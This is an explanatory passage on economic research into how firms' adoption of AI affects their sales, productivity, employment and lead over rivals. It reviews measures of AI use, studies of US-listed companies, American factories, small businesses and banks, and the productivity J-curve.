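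Measuring different technologies together can hide opposite effects. *From the firm- to the application-level* (Castellacci, 2026) summarises a study of China from 2010 to 2020 in which cloud computing lowered industry concentration and AI raised it. A measure that counted both as "digital investment" might have shown no effect on concentration.

One solution is to look at firms that made the other changes without adopting AI. If insurers that replaced their chief executive but bought no AI sped up by 1 point, perhaps only 2 of A's 3 points came from AI. Babina and colleagues similarly controlled for investment in robots, other information technology and other data analysis. But such controls can remove some of AI's own effect. If A moved to the cloud only because its AI needed it, the cloud's benefits may be part of that effect.

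### How to tell how much AI a firm has

All these methods need a measure of which firms use AI and how much. Babina (2026), in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, reviews the available data and argues that different measures can lead to different conclusions because they capture different things. Measures differ in whether they cover inventing AI or using it, skills built inside the firm or work bought from outside, and what a firm does or what investors believe about it.

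| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Résumés | AI-skilled people the firm employs | Vendor tools that other staff use |
| Job adverts | AI skills the firm wants to hire | Unfilled posts and training for existing staff |
| Installed software | AI products the firm has | Whether anyone uses them, and systems the firm built |
| Company filings | What a public company tells investors | Private firms, and AI that a company doesn't mention |
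| Usage logs | How much staff use a particular product | Other vendors' products and the firm's own systems |
| Surveys | Use that managers know about, including at small private firms | Use that managers don't know about, and often how much AI the firm uses |

Babina and colleagues built their résumé measure from job adverts. They scored about 15,000 skills by how often each appeared alongside core AI skills such as machine learning. TensorFlow, a tool for building AI models, scored 0.9, and Microsoft Office scored 0.003. They then searched for the highest-scoring skills in a database of 535 million career profiles, which covered about 64% of US workers but slightly over-represented highly skilled ones. Because people update their profiles late, the researchers stopped at 2018, although they collected the data in 2021. The measure would much more easily detect an insurer that hires engineers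 to build a claims system than one that gives its clerks a chatbot. Adding AI software from outside suppliers to the measure gave very similar results.

Job adverts are more current. Schubert checked the advert measure against what executives told investors and found that they agreed closely across industries. This supports the measure, but doesn't show that adverts rank two competing insurers correctly.

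*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) extracts the paragraphs of annual reports that contain AI-related words and scores each company from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means that the report mentions no current use of AI, and 5 means that AI is central to the company's strategy and financial performance. A company that uses AI but doesn't mention it in its report can therefore score 1. The top score also depends partly on the company's account of its own results, so a link between high scores and strong performance may partly reflect how the score is defined.

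Payment records have some of the same gaps as usage logs. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* acknowledges that its figures probably miss firms that use Google's Gemini at no extra charge through their office software. Survey results depend on how the question is worded, as the Census Bureau's changes to its question showed.

Counting adopters as non-adopters lowers the estimated effect of AI. If AI adds 3 percentage points to growth, but a quarter of the firms counted as non-adopters also use it, the comparison group's growth is 0.75 points too high and the estimated effect falls to 2.25 points.

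A measure can also miss a whole class of firms. Castellacci notes that patent records cover only firms that develop AI, while a single vendor's logs cover only firms that buy it. In Germany in 2023, about 70% of firms using AI relied mainly on systems developed by others and only about 15% relied mainly on their own, so patents would poorly represent the typical adopter. Only six of the 44 studies Castellacci reviewed compared firms that build AI with firms that buy it.

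Some cases are hard to classify with any of these measures. Castellacci describes how the consulting firm KPMG bought an AI assistant from the software company SAP and gave it 200,000 pages of notes from earlier projects. Coding errors halved, and consultants reported saving about 90 minutes a day. KPMG's rivals can't buy that archive, but usage logs would show only a product that they can buy, and patents would show nothing. Castellacci therefore recommends recording each use of AI separately instead of giving the whole firm one label. Separate records would also help in studying lasting gaps, because rivals that both count as adopters may not have comparable AI.

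### Following matched rivals after the slower one adopts

The longer researchers follow A and B, the more their estimate of AI's effect depends on how A would have grown without it. Suppose the two have equal sales when A adopts AI, and four years later A's sales are 30% above B's. B then adopts comparable AI, and both grow 7% a year for another five years, so A is still 30% ahead. AI accounts for all of that lasting gap if A's old growth advantage over B would have ended when A adopted. But if that advantage would have continued for all nine years, A would have been 29% ahead without AI.

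A better design compares rivals that were alike before either adopted AI. Suppose competitor M matched A for several years in size, growth, cash and digital systems, with both firms' sales growing 7% a year. After A adopts AI, its sales grow 10% a year, while M loses some customers to A and grows 6%. Four years later, A's sales are 16% higher than M's, and M adopts comparable AI. If the two then grow at the same rate, A keeps its 16% lead. If M grows 9% a year and A grows 7%, the lead falls to 6% after five years and disappears after about eight.

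Researchers would need to compare many pairs of similar firms in which one adopted AI earlier, because the gap in a single pair could be due to luck. They would also need to record how deeply each firm used AI, whether it built or bought it, and what happened to firms that closed or merged. Ideally, the later adopter would have been delayed by chance, for example because a vendor reached its region last. If it waited because its managers were slow to respond to everything, the early adopter's lead might come from better management. Comparing both firms with similar ones in markets without AI would show how much of the gap came from the early adopter's gains and how much from the later adopter's losses.

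Researchers can't yet complete this design for the chatbots that followed ChatGPT because they are too recent, but they have a better chance with older kinds of AI. The German survey that Czarnitzki and colleagues used separates firms that adopted AI before 2015, between 2015 and 2019, and in 2020 or later. For example, an insurer that adopted in 2014 and a similar rival that adopted in 2020 have now both had AI for more than five years. Researchers could compare the two if they could also show that the firms used comparable AI.

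## Have firms that invested more in AI outgrown their rivals?

During the 2010s, the American companies that most increased their share of AI-skilled employees also grew the most. Babina and colleagues compared 1,052 US-listed companies outside the technology sector, using résumés to measure how that share changed between 2010 and 2018. They controlled for each company's broad sector and for its size, age, cash and location in 2010.

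AI staff made up only 0.04% of listed companies' employees in 2007 and 0.29% in 2018. At the median company, the share did not rise after 2010. At the 90th percentile it rose by 0.35 percentage points, equivalent to 35 more people at an insurer with 10,000 employees. The researchers report their results per standard deviation, a measure of how widely companies differ. Because most companies were near zero and a few were far above it, one standard deviation is probably close to the difference between a company that invested seriously in AI and one that did almost nothing.

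Over the eight years, one standard deviation more AI investment was associated with 19.5% more sales (about 2% a year), 18.1% more employees and a 22.3% higher market value. The top quarter of AI investors increased their sales by 31% more than the rest, and the top tenth by 54% more.

A few dozen engineers are unlikely to have produced that growth alone. Babina and colleagues caution that the figures don't measure the return on hiring AI staff alone, because companies that hired them probably also spent more on developing products.

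The link between AI investment and growth held after the researchers controlled for spending on robots and other information technology, and for each company's growth from 2000 to 2008. It also held when they compared companies within much narrower industries, where companies are more likely to be direct competitors, although the estimate was less precise. In yearly data, companies that were about to invest in AI were growing no faster than others, and their extra sales appeared two to three years after the investment.

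The gains depended on how big a company already was. The table groups companies by their number of employees in 2010, relative to others in their sector, and shows the extra growth associated with one standard deviation more AI investment.

| Size in 2010 | Sales | Employees | Market value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest third | −0.1% | −2.1% | 0.8% |
| Middle third | 18.3% | 15.7% | 17.0% |
| Largest third | 20.4% | 18.2% | 24.2% |

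The figures for the smallest third are too close to zero to show any effect. The largest difference is between the smallest and middle thirds, which looks more like a minimum size for benefiting from AI than an advantage that keeps growing with scale. Babina and colleagues, however, suggest that large companies benefit more because they collect more data. Leaving out the largest 5% of companies hardly changed the overall result.

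Sales at listed companies grew by 17% more for each additional standard deviation of AI investment in their industry, even as the industries that invested more became more concentrated. Some of the new sales at firms that invested in AI may have come from competitors, but if all of them had, total sales would not have grown faster in those industries.

### New products and unchanged productivity

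A company can outgrow its rivals without becoming more efficient than they are. For example, an insurer that grows from 1,000 employees and $500 million in sales to 1,200 employees and $600 million still sells $500,000 per employee. Companies that invested in AI grew in roughly this way. Babina and colleagues found no clear change in their sales per worker or total factor productivity (TFP), and their operating costs rose about as fast as their sales.

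The growth seems to have come from new products. Firms that invested one standard deviation more in AI had about 13% more trademarks, which companies register when a product is ready to sell, and about 23% more product patents. Patents on production processes did not increase. Caterpillar, for example, built AI into the machines it sells to make them safer and more flexible. An insurer might similarly offer a motor policy that uses AI to set the price from data on how the customer drives.

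This kind of lead lasts as long as rivals can't offer something similar. A patent can stop rivals from copying an invention for up to 20 years, but a trademark protects only a name, and many services have neither.

*AI Adoption and Firm Performance* (Alekseeva, Giné and colleagues, 2020), a preliminary draft, measured AI by the share of a company's job adverts that asked for AI skills. It compared 1,302 US-listed companies in 2010–2011 and 2017–2018, again leaving out the technology sector. Companies that increased their demand for AI skills more had faster growth in sales and in spending on buildings and equipment. They also had higher sales per employee and profit margins, but both links disappeared when the researchers used yearly data on 4,868 companies and compared each company with its own average. TFP was not linked to demand for AI skills in the comparison between the two periods.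 The researchers therefore conclude that AI had no robust relationship with productivity.

The two studies agree on growth, but they are not independent, because both used job adverts from the same supplier and covered US-listed companies in the same years. Their agreement shows that the result does not depend on exactly which skills count as AI, but gives little evidence about whether it would hold for private companies or in other countries.

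Alekseeva and colleagues also found that AI skills among managers accounted for most of the link with growth, while AI skills among IT specialists had no robust link with any outcome. The share of companies looking for managers with AI skills rose from 4% to 22% over the period. The stronger link for managers fits the idea that AI helps a company grow only when somebody who runs the work knows where to use it. But growth may have come first, since a company expanding into new markets needs more managers and may ask for AI skills because they are fashionable.

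### Did universities raise growth in some other way?

Growing companies can afford more AI staff, so growth may have caused the investment. To deal with this, Babina and colleagues used an instrumental variable based on where each company's scientists and engineers had studied:

exposure = share of the company's science and engineering staff in 2010 who graduated from universities strong in AI research

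A university generally counted as strong in AI research if it was in the top 5% by number of AI researchers at some point between 2005 and 2009. Few businesses wanted AI staff before about 2012. Between then and 2018, the share of new graduates who took AI jobs tripled to about 1.5% at the strong universities and stayed below 0.5% elsewhere. Companies tend to keep recruiting from the same universities, and the average company hired 44% of its new graduates from five of them. An insurer whose engineers happened to come from Carnegie Mellon could therefore find AI staff more easily in 2015 than one whose engineers came from a university with little AI research.

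With all controls included, each standard deviation of extra AI investment that came from this exposure raised sales by 32%, employment by 33% and market value by 36%. These estimates are larger than those from the simple comparisons but much less precise. The 95% confidence interval for sales runs from about 2% to 62%, which is evidence of a positive effect but not of one larger than the 19.5% in the simple comparison.

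The method works only if the universities affected companies' growth through AI alone. Universities with many AI researchers might also train better programmers, or be more prestigious and so attract companies that would have done well anyway. Babina and colleagues therefore controlled for links to universities strong in the rest of computer science and for links to the ten highest-ranked universities. Companies might also have foreseen the AI boom and started recruiting early from universities with many AI researchers. But the companies with more exposure had not shifted their hiring towards these universities between 2005 and 2010, and they had not been growing faster before 2010.

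These tests account well for advantages that existed before 2010, but less well for anything that began to matter at the same time as commercial AI. The same universities may have been quick to teach cloud software, smartphone apps and the handling of very large datasets, all of which could help an insurer grow without AI. The number of computer science researchers a university had in 2009 is a poor guide to what its students learned in 2015.

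Location may also explain some of the growth. Companies hired 38% of their new graduates from universities in their home state, and the strong universities included Stanford and New York University, in places where business may have boomed in the 2010s for many reasons. When the researchers compared companies only with others in the same state, the estimated effect on sales fell from 47% to 32%. Both figures are imprecise, so the drop could be chance, but it is what we would expect if local booms explained part of the growth. Same-state comparisons can also miss local booms, because they group Silicon Valley with California's inland farming towns. The study also controlled for local wages and education in 2010, but not for how the local economy changed afterwards.

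The instrument therefore makes it much less likely that firms invested more in AI simply because growth gave them the money. It is less convincing as a way to separate the effect of AI on growth from the effect of other new skills the same graduates brought.

### Productivity gains after 2018

More recent data do show a link with productivity. In *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, Babina, He and Jiang (2026) used a new measure of AI investment based on staff with skills ranging from machine learning to generative AI and agents. They found that US-listed companies that invested one standard deviation more in AI had productivity growth about one percentage point a year higher from 2018 to 2024, but found no such link over the previous decade.

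*Fact of the Week* (Long 2026) reports a total of 6.2 percentage points more growth in sales per worker and 7.5 points more in TFP over the six years. The TFP figure is about a seventh of the gap between plants at the 75th and 25th percentiles of TFP in the average US manufacturing industry. Long also reports that acquisitions, offshoring, the pandemic and earlier productivity trends do not explain the result. The link could still reflect other improvements that managers made at the same time.

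It is unclear why the gains came so late. AI may take years to pay off, and Babina notes that the gains build gradually. But a delay of a few years is not enough to explain the earlier absence of gains, because the 2024 study found that AI investment from 2010 to 2014 had no clear effect on productivity by 2018.

The work that AI staff do has also changed. Babina, He and Jiang used job descriptions to identify jobs that build organization capital. An engineer builds it by turning the judgement of an insurer's best claims handlers into a system that everyone can use, but not by producing a single forecast for one meeting. Long reports that the share of AI jobs that build organization capital rose from about half in 2010 to nearly two thirds in 2024, while the share among other jobs stayed at about a third. The productivity gains came from the AI jobs that build organization capital. The rise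 in their share is probably too small to account for the whole change, so better technology and larger AI teams may have contributed too.

According to Babina, the gains were especially strong at companies that began with less organization capital. This points to such companies catching up rather than to a widening gap. Suppose insurer A has good manuals and systems and is 20% more productive than insurer B, which relies on what its longest-serving staff remember. Both make the same investment in AI. It helps B record and reuse the kind of knowledge that A organised years ago, so it adds 1.4 percentage points a year to B's productivity growth and only 0.6 points to A's. After six years, A's lead has shrunk from 20% to about 15%.

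But B catches up only if it invests. If A spends two and a half times as much as B and its gains rise in proportion, A gains 1.5 points a year and stays ahead. This is realistic, because Chatterji and colleagues found that companies with more past administrative spending, a rough measure of organization capital, were more likely to buy ChatGPT Enterprise. A company with little organization capital can also lead its industry, perhaps because it owns a valuable patent. Larger gains at that company would widen the gap.

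### Earnings calls and Italian accounts

Rice and Guerrini (2026), in *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, measured adoption by what companies told investors and found much less favourable results. They used a language model to search 340,361 earnings calls, in which executives present results and answer analysts' questions, for statements that a company was using or investing in AI. Their data cover 13,331 listed companies in more than 90 countries from 2010 to 2025. They counted a company as an adopter once it had made such statements in two consecutive quarters.

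Adopters were already larger and growing faster than other companies before they adopted AI. Rice and Guerrini therefore matched 1,296 of them with companies in the same sector that had similar size, profit margins and recent growth but never reported using AI. The table shows how adopters' yearly growth changed relative to their matches over roughly the first three years after adoption.

| Difference in yearly growth | Before ChatGPT | Since ChatGPT |
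|---|---|---|
| Revenue | −1.8 points | +0.7 points (not significant) |
| Employees | −0.3 points (not significant) | −0.7 points |
| Revenue per employee | −1.4 points | +1.6 points (borderline) |

Before ChatGPT, adopters fell behind similar companies on revenue. Since then, adopters have roughly kept pace while adding fewer employees. The earliest adopters appear only in the first column and those that adopted from late 2022 only in the second, so the improvement doesn't prove that early losses turned into gains, as a productivity J-curve would predict. Rising interest rates and the fall in technology shares after 2021 may also have affected adopters more than the companies they were matched with.

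In an earlier draft, Rice and Guerrini compared adopters with all other companies and found no effect on employment growth. The slowdown appeared only when they matched adopters with companies that had been growing equally fast. But they could match fewer than half of the 2,756 adopters they identified, and the rest may have had no close equivalent.

In Italy, firms that used AI did better than firms that considered it unimportant. *The economic impact of artificial intelligence* (Ropele and Tagliabracci, 2026) linked a Bank of Italy survey of firms with at least 50 employees to the firms' accounts. In late 2024, 11% of firms said they already used AI and 33% said it was not important to their business. The study compared how these two groups changed between 2016–2022 and 2023–2024. Value added per employee (sales minus bought-in inputs, divided by staff) rose by 5.2% more at adopters. Their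 operating profit before depreciation, as a share of sales, rose by 2 percentage points more, while total employment did not clearly change.

Adopters' selling prices didn't change noticeably relative to other firms' either. Adopters seem to have kept their savings as profit, but they expected to raise prices by less than other firms over the following year, so customers may eventually get some of the benefit.

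The Italian survey did not record when each firm adopted AI, so the researchers assumed that the effects began in 2023. An insurer that had used AI since 2019 would count as a non-adopter for four years, and any gains it made in those years would make its later improvement look smaller. The survey question also listed cloud computing and robotics as examples of AI, so some firms counted as adopters may have used little that most people would call AI. Firms that consider AI unimportant may also be in quite different businesses from those that use it. The study controlled for only four broad sectors, so it is weak evidence about direct competitors.

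### What executives report

In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, more than 80% of firms said that AI had changed neither their employment nor their productivity over the previous three years. Since about 70% of the firms used AI, most users must have reported no effect. Executives predicted that AI would raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years.

A small average effect doesn't rule out a gap between rivals. If AI raised productivity by 10% at one insurer in ten and did nothing for the others, 90% would report no effect and the average gain would be only 1%, but the insurers that benefited would have a substantial lead over the rest.

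Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, asked 734 finance executives in the US how much AI had changed their company's revenue and employment. They then worked out what the answers implied for productivity:

implied productivity growth = change in revenue due to AI − change in employment due to AI

The average was 0.6% in 2025, and executives' forecasts for 2026 implied 1.8%. When asked directly about output per worker, executives gave higher figures. Baslandze and colleagues think some improvements had not yet raised revenue, but executives may also be too optimistic about a tool they chose to buy. The numbers are rough because executives picked ranges such as "1 to 5%", which the researchers converted to midpoints.

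Much as in the 2010s, the implied gains were larger at companies that invested in AI to improve products or reach customers than at those that invested to cut labour costs. The gains also depended more on whether a company had invested in AI at all than on how much it had spent. Most of the spending went on subscriptions, services and training. If the early gains come from subscriptions that rivals can quickly buy too, they probably won't keep a company ahead for long.

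PwC, a consulting firm that sells advice on AI, reports much more unequal gains. According to its *AI Performance survey April 2026* (2026), 20% of companies capture 74% of AI's economic gains. The figure comes from interviews with 1,217 senior executives, mostly at large listed companies in 25 sectors, about the revenue and efficiency gains they were seeing from AI. It therefore describes how executives' own estimates vary across large companies in many industries, and doesn't show that any company has pulled ahead of rivals in its own industry.

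Part of the inequality comes from how such figures are calculated. If you rank companies by their gains, the top fifth will always have more than a fifth of the total unless all the gains are equal. If the gains are measured in dollars, company size also matters. Suppose AI raises every company's revenue by 1%, and the largest fifth of companies have 74% of all revenue. They will then get 74% of the gains, even though every company has grown at the same rate.

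Cheesley (2026), in *Minority Of Firms Ahead In AI Race*, quotes PwC's Joe Atkinson as saying that the "most AI-fit" companies had AI-driven financial performance 7.2 times as high as the others. The term "most AI-fit" suggests that PwC ranked companies by how they used AI and not by their results, which would make the comparison more informative. PwC also found that the leading companies were twice as likely to have redesigned their workflows around AI. But companies that redesign their work well are probably good at other things too, and a single round of interviews can't show whether the same companies will lead next year.

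### Why the results differ

The studies of company data measured quite different things.

| Study | Companies and period | Measure of AI | What went with more AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babina and colleagues | US-listed, outside technology, 2010–2018 | AI staff on résumés | Higher sales and employment, same productivity |
| Alekseeva and colleagues | US-listed, outside technology, 2010–2018 | AI skills in job adverts | Higher sales, no robust change in productivity |
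| Babina, He and Jiang | US-listed, 2018–2024 | AI-skilled staff | Higher productivity |
| Rice and Guerrini | Listed in over 90 countries, 2010–2025 | Statements in earnings calls | Lower revenue growth before ChatGPT, lower employment growth since |
| Ropele and Tagliabracci | Italian firms with 50 or more employees, 2016–2024 | Managers' answers in 2024 | Higher productivity and profit, same employment |

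The findings conflict most sharply on sales in the years before ChatGPT. Sales rose at companies that hired AI staff but lagged at companies that talked about AI to investors. Differences in how deeply companies used AI probably explain much of this conflict. Rice and Guerrini counted a pilot of a customer service chatbot as using AI, so an insurer that mentioned one in two consecutive investor calls would be an adopter, though it would barely show up in a count of AI engineers.

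Timing also matters, because the extra sales in the résumé data took two to three years to appear. Rice and Guerrini averaged over the first three years after adoption, so much of their period came before such gains would appear. The technology sector explains some of the rest. When Rice and Guerrini left out American technology companies, the average revenue shortfall over the whole period fell from 1.1 to 0.7 percentage points a year and was no longer statistically significant.

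The results for employment differ partly because companies have changed how they use AI. In 2015, about 80% of the companies that mentioned their use of AI in earnings calls were putting it into products for customers. By the end of 2025, the largest group (46%) used it both in products and for internal work, and about 20% used it only internally. Companies need people to make and sell a new product, but an internal tool can let them grow without hiring.

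### How long the gaps have lasted

The best evidence on whether the gains last comes from the 2010s. In the yearly résumé data, the extra sales that followed an AI investment were still there five years later. But the sales figures end in 2016, so the five-year estimate depends on AI staff hired by 2011, when very few companies had any.

Babina and colleagues also found that companies that invested more in AI between 2010 and 2015 grew faster between 2015 and 2020. Their rivals had several years to respond, so this comes close to showing a lasting gap in size. But the early investors may have kept adding AI staff after 2015 and replaced fading gains with new ones, so the finding doesn't show that the original lead lasted by itself. The estimate also combines rivals that responded with rivals that never invested, so it doesn't show what happened to the lead over those that responded.

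The productivity gap between companies that invested more in AI and those that invested less was still widening from 2018 to 2024, but it could close once the slower companies invest as much. Productivity gains were larger at companies with little organization capital, which is a reason to expect the gap to narrow.

Rice and Guerrini followed companies for about three years after adoption and compared them only with companies that never reported using AI, so they could not see what happens when a rival catches up. The Italian study had only two years of data after its assumed start date. Its comparison also left out another 28% of firms, which said in late 2024 that they planned to adopt AI within two years. If those firms have since done so, their accounts for the next few years will provide a better test of whether late adoption closes the 5.2% productivity gap.

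## Does adoption set older firms back before it helps them?

Firms have to spend time and money rebuilding work around AI before they benefit from it. This can produce a productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity falls after adoption and rises later. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) explain this pattern as a measurement problem. Firms that adopt a major new technology also have to develop new processes, products and skills, and statisticians often leave these valuable intangible assets out of output.

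Suppose an insurer takes a tenth of its staff and equipment off their usual work for a year to build a new claims process.

| | Before | Rebuilding year | Later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output that statisticians count | $120 million | $108 million | $123 million |
| Value of the new process | None | $12 million | None added |
| Inputs that statisticians count | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
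| Yearly cost of using the new process | None | None | $2.5 million |
| Measured productivity | 1.20 | 1.08 | 1.23 |
| Productivity with the process included | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

The insurer is equally efficient in all three columns. Its measured productivity falls by 10% in the rebuilding year because nobody counts the new process as output. It then rises to 2.5% above its original level because nobody counts the process as an input.

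The error can be large across a whole economy. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that counting the intangible assets that go with computer hardware and software would raise the level of US total factor productivity (TFP) at the end of 2017 by 15.9%. In Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson's 2018 working paper, the figure for the end of 2004 was 11.3%, and the effect of AI-related assets was still small.

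A dip can also be a real loss rather than a mismeasured investment. If claims pile up while the clerks learn the new system, the insurer loses output and gets no asset in return, and it may lose customers to a rival that left its claims process alone.

### What happened in American factories

In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for both a dip and a recovery among manufacturers that adopted AI. They used two Census Bureau surveys, one on AI use at about 28,500 plants in 2021 and the other of about 55,000 firms in 2017. They could follow those firms' results from 2012 to 2021. The data predate ChatGPT, so the AI was used for tasks like inspecting products with cameras, scheduling maintenance or forecasting sales. About 23% of plants used any AI in 2021.

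The researchers scored each plant on how widely it used AI. Among plants with similar size, age, industry, management, buildings, equipment and other digital technology, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 1.33% lower total factor productivity. That estimate is sensitive to the controls, since the shortfall was only 0.3% and not statistically significant before the researchers accounted for buildings and equipment.

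Well-run plants may be more likely to adopt AI, which would make AI look better than it is. McElheran and colleagues therefore used an instrumental variable based on whether a plant said that a lack of AI expertise had prevented or delayed its use of AI, as about 12% did. They assumed that this answer was related to productivity only through AI use, because a plant can lack AI skills and still be good at manufacturing.

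Plants that did not report a lack of expertise scored 0.083 standard deviations higher on AI use, and their output per worker was about 6% lower. Dividing one difference by the other, in logarithms, gives

AI's effect on output per worker = −0.064 ÷ 0.083 = −0.77

which is a fall of about 54% for each standard deviation of AI use. The same method gives a 44% fall in TFP, with a 95% confidence interval from 13% to 65%, and a loss of about $11 million at the average plant, which is roughly its entire yearly profit.

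These figures apply only to the roughly 3% of plants in the sample whose use of AI depended on whether they already had the skills, and those plants were not typical. Existing skills didn't decide the matter for other plants, because those that expected large gains would have hired the engineers they lacked, and those with no use for AI would not have adopted it even with skilled staff. The 3% often belonged to larger companies and spent more than most on cloud computing, but they were 60% less likely than average to be highly digitised and about half as likely to share a site with their company's headquarters. They probably had poor data for AI to learn from and little help from senior managers.

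### How far to trust the 44%

Having the skills raised AI use by only a twelfth of a standard deviation, so the calculation multiplies the observed productivity difference, and any error in it, by twelve. If plants that did not report a lack of expertise were about 5% less productive for some unrelated reason, the true effect of AI on TFP would be zero.

A manager who names a lack of AI expertise has probably thought about what AI could do for the plant. Some managers who don't name it have never seriously considered AI, and 28% of plants said they had no use for it. If the managers who had looked into AI were also better at running factories, their plants would be more productive whether or not AI did any harm. The researchers controlled for management practices and workers' education, which should remove some, but perhaps not all, of this difference.

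McElheran and colleagues assume that expertise affects productivity only through AI use. They tested this on two groups in which expertise made no clear difference to AI use: job shops, which make small batches to order, and firms with only one plant. If the assumption holds, expertise should have no link with productivity in either group. The differences in productivity were small, at about 2% for job shops and 1% for single-plant firms. But the confidence intervals extend to shortfalls of about 8% and 6.5%, so neither test can rule out a gap as large as the 6% on which the main estimate is based.

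The instrument therefore gives some reason to think that poorly prepared plants lost output, but the size of the loss is very uncertain. The researchers also found, using the same instrument, that AI increased stocks of half-finished goods and the number of robots, and reduced employment. These changes fit a real disruption, but all of these estimates would be wrong if the instrument were invalid.

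The researchers got a more believable figure by assuming that hardly any firms used AI in 2012 and measuring how each firm changed by 2017. One standard deviation more AI use went with a 2.6% fall in sales and a 1.9% fall in TFP, relative to firms that used less. Other changes in the same five years could still explain part of the fall. For example, a new competitor might have taken a firm's customers and pushed it to try AI.

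### Did the early adopters recover?

Firms that used more AI in 2017 grew faster from 2017 to 2021. One standard deviation more AI use was associated with 0.8% more employment growth over the four years, 0.5% more revenue growth and 0.3% more growth in labour productivity.

These gains are much smaller than the earlier losses. A firm that had lost 2.6% of its sales and regained 0.5% every four years would need more than 20 years to recover. The recovery may speed up, and listed companies that invested in AI had larger productivity gains after 2018. But the manufacturing data cover only the beginning of an upturn. Part of that upturn may not be a gain from AI, because sales would also recover if the disruption ended.

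The growth figures also leave out firms that closed before 2021, and a small difference in closures could reverse the result. Suppose 100 adopters and 100 non-adopters start with equal sales. Ten non-adopters close and the other 90 don't grow, while 11 adopters close and the other 89 grow by 0.5%. The surviving adopters have grown faster, but adopters' total sales have fallen further. McElheran and colleagues accept that their estimates of later growth are probably too favourable.

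Averages also hide a large difference by age. For each standard deviation of AI use, the researchers' estimates for 2012 to 2017 imply

change in log TFP = 0.079 − 0.031 × log of the firm's age

so firms younger than about 13 gained and older ones lost. Applying this formula and its equivalents for later growth to firms of three ages gives the following results.

| Age of firm | TFP, 2012–2017 | Revenue growth, 2017–2021 | Labour productivity growth, 2017–2021 |
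|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | +0.8% | +1.2% | +0.8% |
| 25 years | −2.0% | +0.4% | +0.3% |
| 50 years | −4.0% | −0.2% | 0.0% |

The firms compared already existed in 2012, when almost none used AI, so even the younger ones were incumbents. The ten-year-old firm shows no dip. The 25-year-old firm dips and then recovers weakly, which is at least the start of a J-curve. The 50-year-old firm dips and shows no recovery by 2021.

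Strategy mattered as well as age. Firms that focused more on new products and new markets had smaller losses, while a focus on low costs made no clear difference. An expanding firm can use AI on additional work, which may disrupt less of what it already does well.

### What older plants gave up

Older plants often depend on routines refined over decades. McElheran and colleagues describe an American car plant where workers wrote problems on whiteboards so that managers could fix them for everyone who did the same job. A plant that installs cameras to find defects may stop holding the meetings where workers discussed them. The cameras can find a badly fitted door, but they may not reveal that a worn tool caused the bad fit. Young firms have fewer such routines to lose, much as new factories had no shafts and belts to write off when industry switched to electric power.

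The survey supports this account. Using the skills instrument again, the researchers estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use lowered management scores at plants 25 or more years old by 0.83 standard deviations. The largest declines were in how often ordinary workers reviewed performance figures and how many employees knew the production targets. Younger plants showed no such decline.

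Using earlier estimates of how much good management raises productivity, the researchers calculate that the decline in management would cut TFP by about 32%. The estimated total loss at older plants is 68%, so they conclude that abandoned practices explain roughly half of it.

That share is probably too high. Percentage losses compound, so a plant that loses 32% of its productivity would have to lose 53% of the remainder to end up 68% down. In logarithms, which account for this, management explains about a third of the total loss. The researchers also controlled for each plant's management score when they estimated the 68%, which should already have removed most of the loss from worse management. Both figures also depend on the skills instrument. AI plausibly displaced useful routines at some older plants, but nobody yet knows how much of their loss came from this.

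A company with several plants may recover some of its loss at the plants that don't use AI. McElheran and colleagues estimate that plants without AI had about 40% higher output per worker if other plants in the same company used it. Workers at one plant may learn from mistakes made at another. The 40% figure also comes from the skills question, however, and is probably too large.

### Small businesses that kept paying for AI

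In more recent data on small businesses, younger firms also do better, but older ones show no dip. The JPMorganChase Institute's *Scaling up* (2026) used bank transactions from about 124,000 small businesses to compare firms that paid for AI regularly with firms that had tried it but did not use it regularly. Lichtenberg reports that regular users took in about $47,000 more revenue in their first year, or 4% of the average firm's $1.2 million.

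Their expenses rose by about $31,000, which left $16,000. That would raise a 10% profit margin to only 10.9%, which fits the Institute's conclusion that margins hardly changed. The owner would still make more money, because the business is bigger.

| Age of business | Revenue compared with firms that only tried AI, months 13 to 18 |
|---|---|
| 3 years or less | 6.1% higher |
| 4 to 7 years | 7.3% higher |
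| 8 years or more | No statistically significant difference |

The oldest group showed no significant gain at any point in the 18 months. Chi Mac, who co-wrote the report, told Lichtenberg that older firms may have processes that make AI harder to integrate, but that the data can't show whether this is the reason.

Comparing regular users with firms that tried AI is better than comparing them with all other firms, because every owner was curious enough to pay for AI at least once. But owners decide whether to keep paying after they have seen how their business is doing. A caterer who just won a large contract will probably keep a subscription that helps with quotes and menus, while one losing customers may cancel it to save money. The first caterer's revenue would grow faster even if the AI had no effect.

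The gain is so large compared with the price of AI that some of it probably had other causes. According to Chase (2026), most small firms that paid for AI in July 2026 spent no more than $50 that month. At $50 a month, a subscription costs $600 a year, so $47,000 of extra revenue would be nearly 80 times its cost. Regular users may spend more than that, and a cheap tool can be very useful. But regular users also put a larger share of their card spending into digital marketing, which could have brought in customers without AI.

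Selection could also produce the difference between age groups. Young firms' growth varies more, because some are taking off while others are close to failing. Suppose AI has no effect, and owners keep paying for it only when business is good. If successful young firms grow by 20% and unsuccessful ones shrink by 10%, regular users will appear to grow 30 percentage points faster than other firms because of AI. If successful old firms grow by 3% and unsuccessful ones shrink by 1%, the apparent gain is only 4 points, which a study could easily miss.

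To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know whether regular users were growing faster in the months before they began to pay. The age pattern agrees with the manufacturing results, which makes it more believable. But the youngest group probably includes many firms that opened after ChatGPT's release, which are new entrants rather than incumbents that adapted well.

### A fall in bank profits that is too large to believe

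*The Innovation Tax* (Kikuchi, 2026) reports a much deeper dip in American banking. The study began with 809 bank holding companies and counted a bank as an adopter if its regulatory filings mentioned terms such as "generative AI" or "ChatGPT". Adopters had a return on equity (yearly profit as a share of the owners' capital) about 0.42 percentage points higher than that of otherwise similar banks. Yet adoption appeared to cut return on equity by 4.28 percentage points. The average return was 10.8%, so a typical bank would lose about 40% of its profit.

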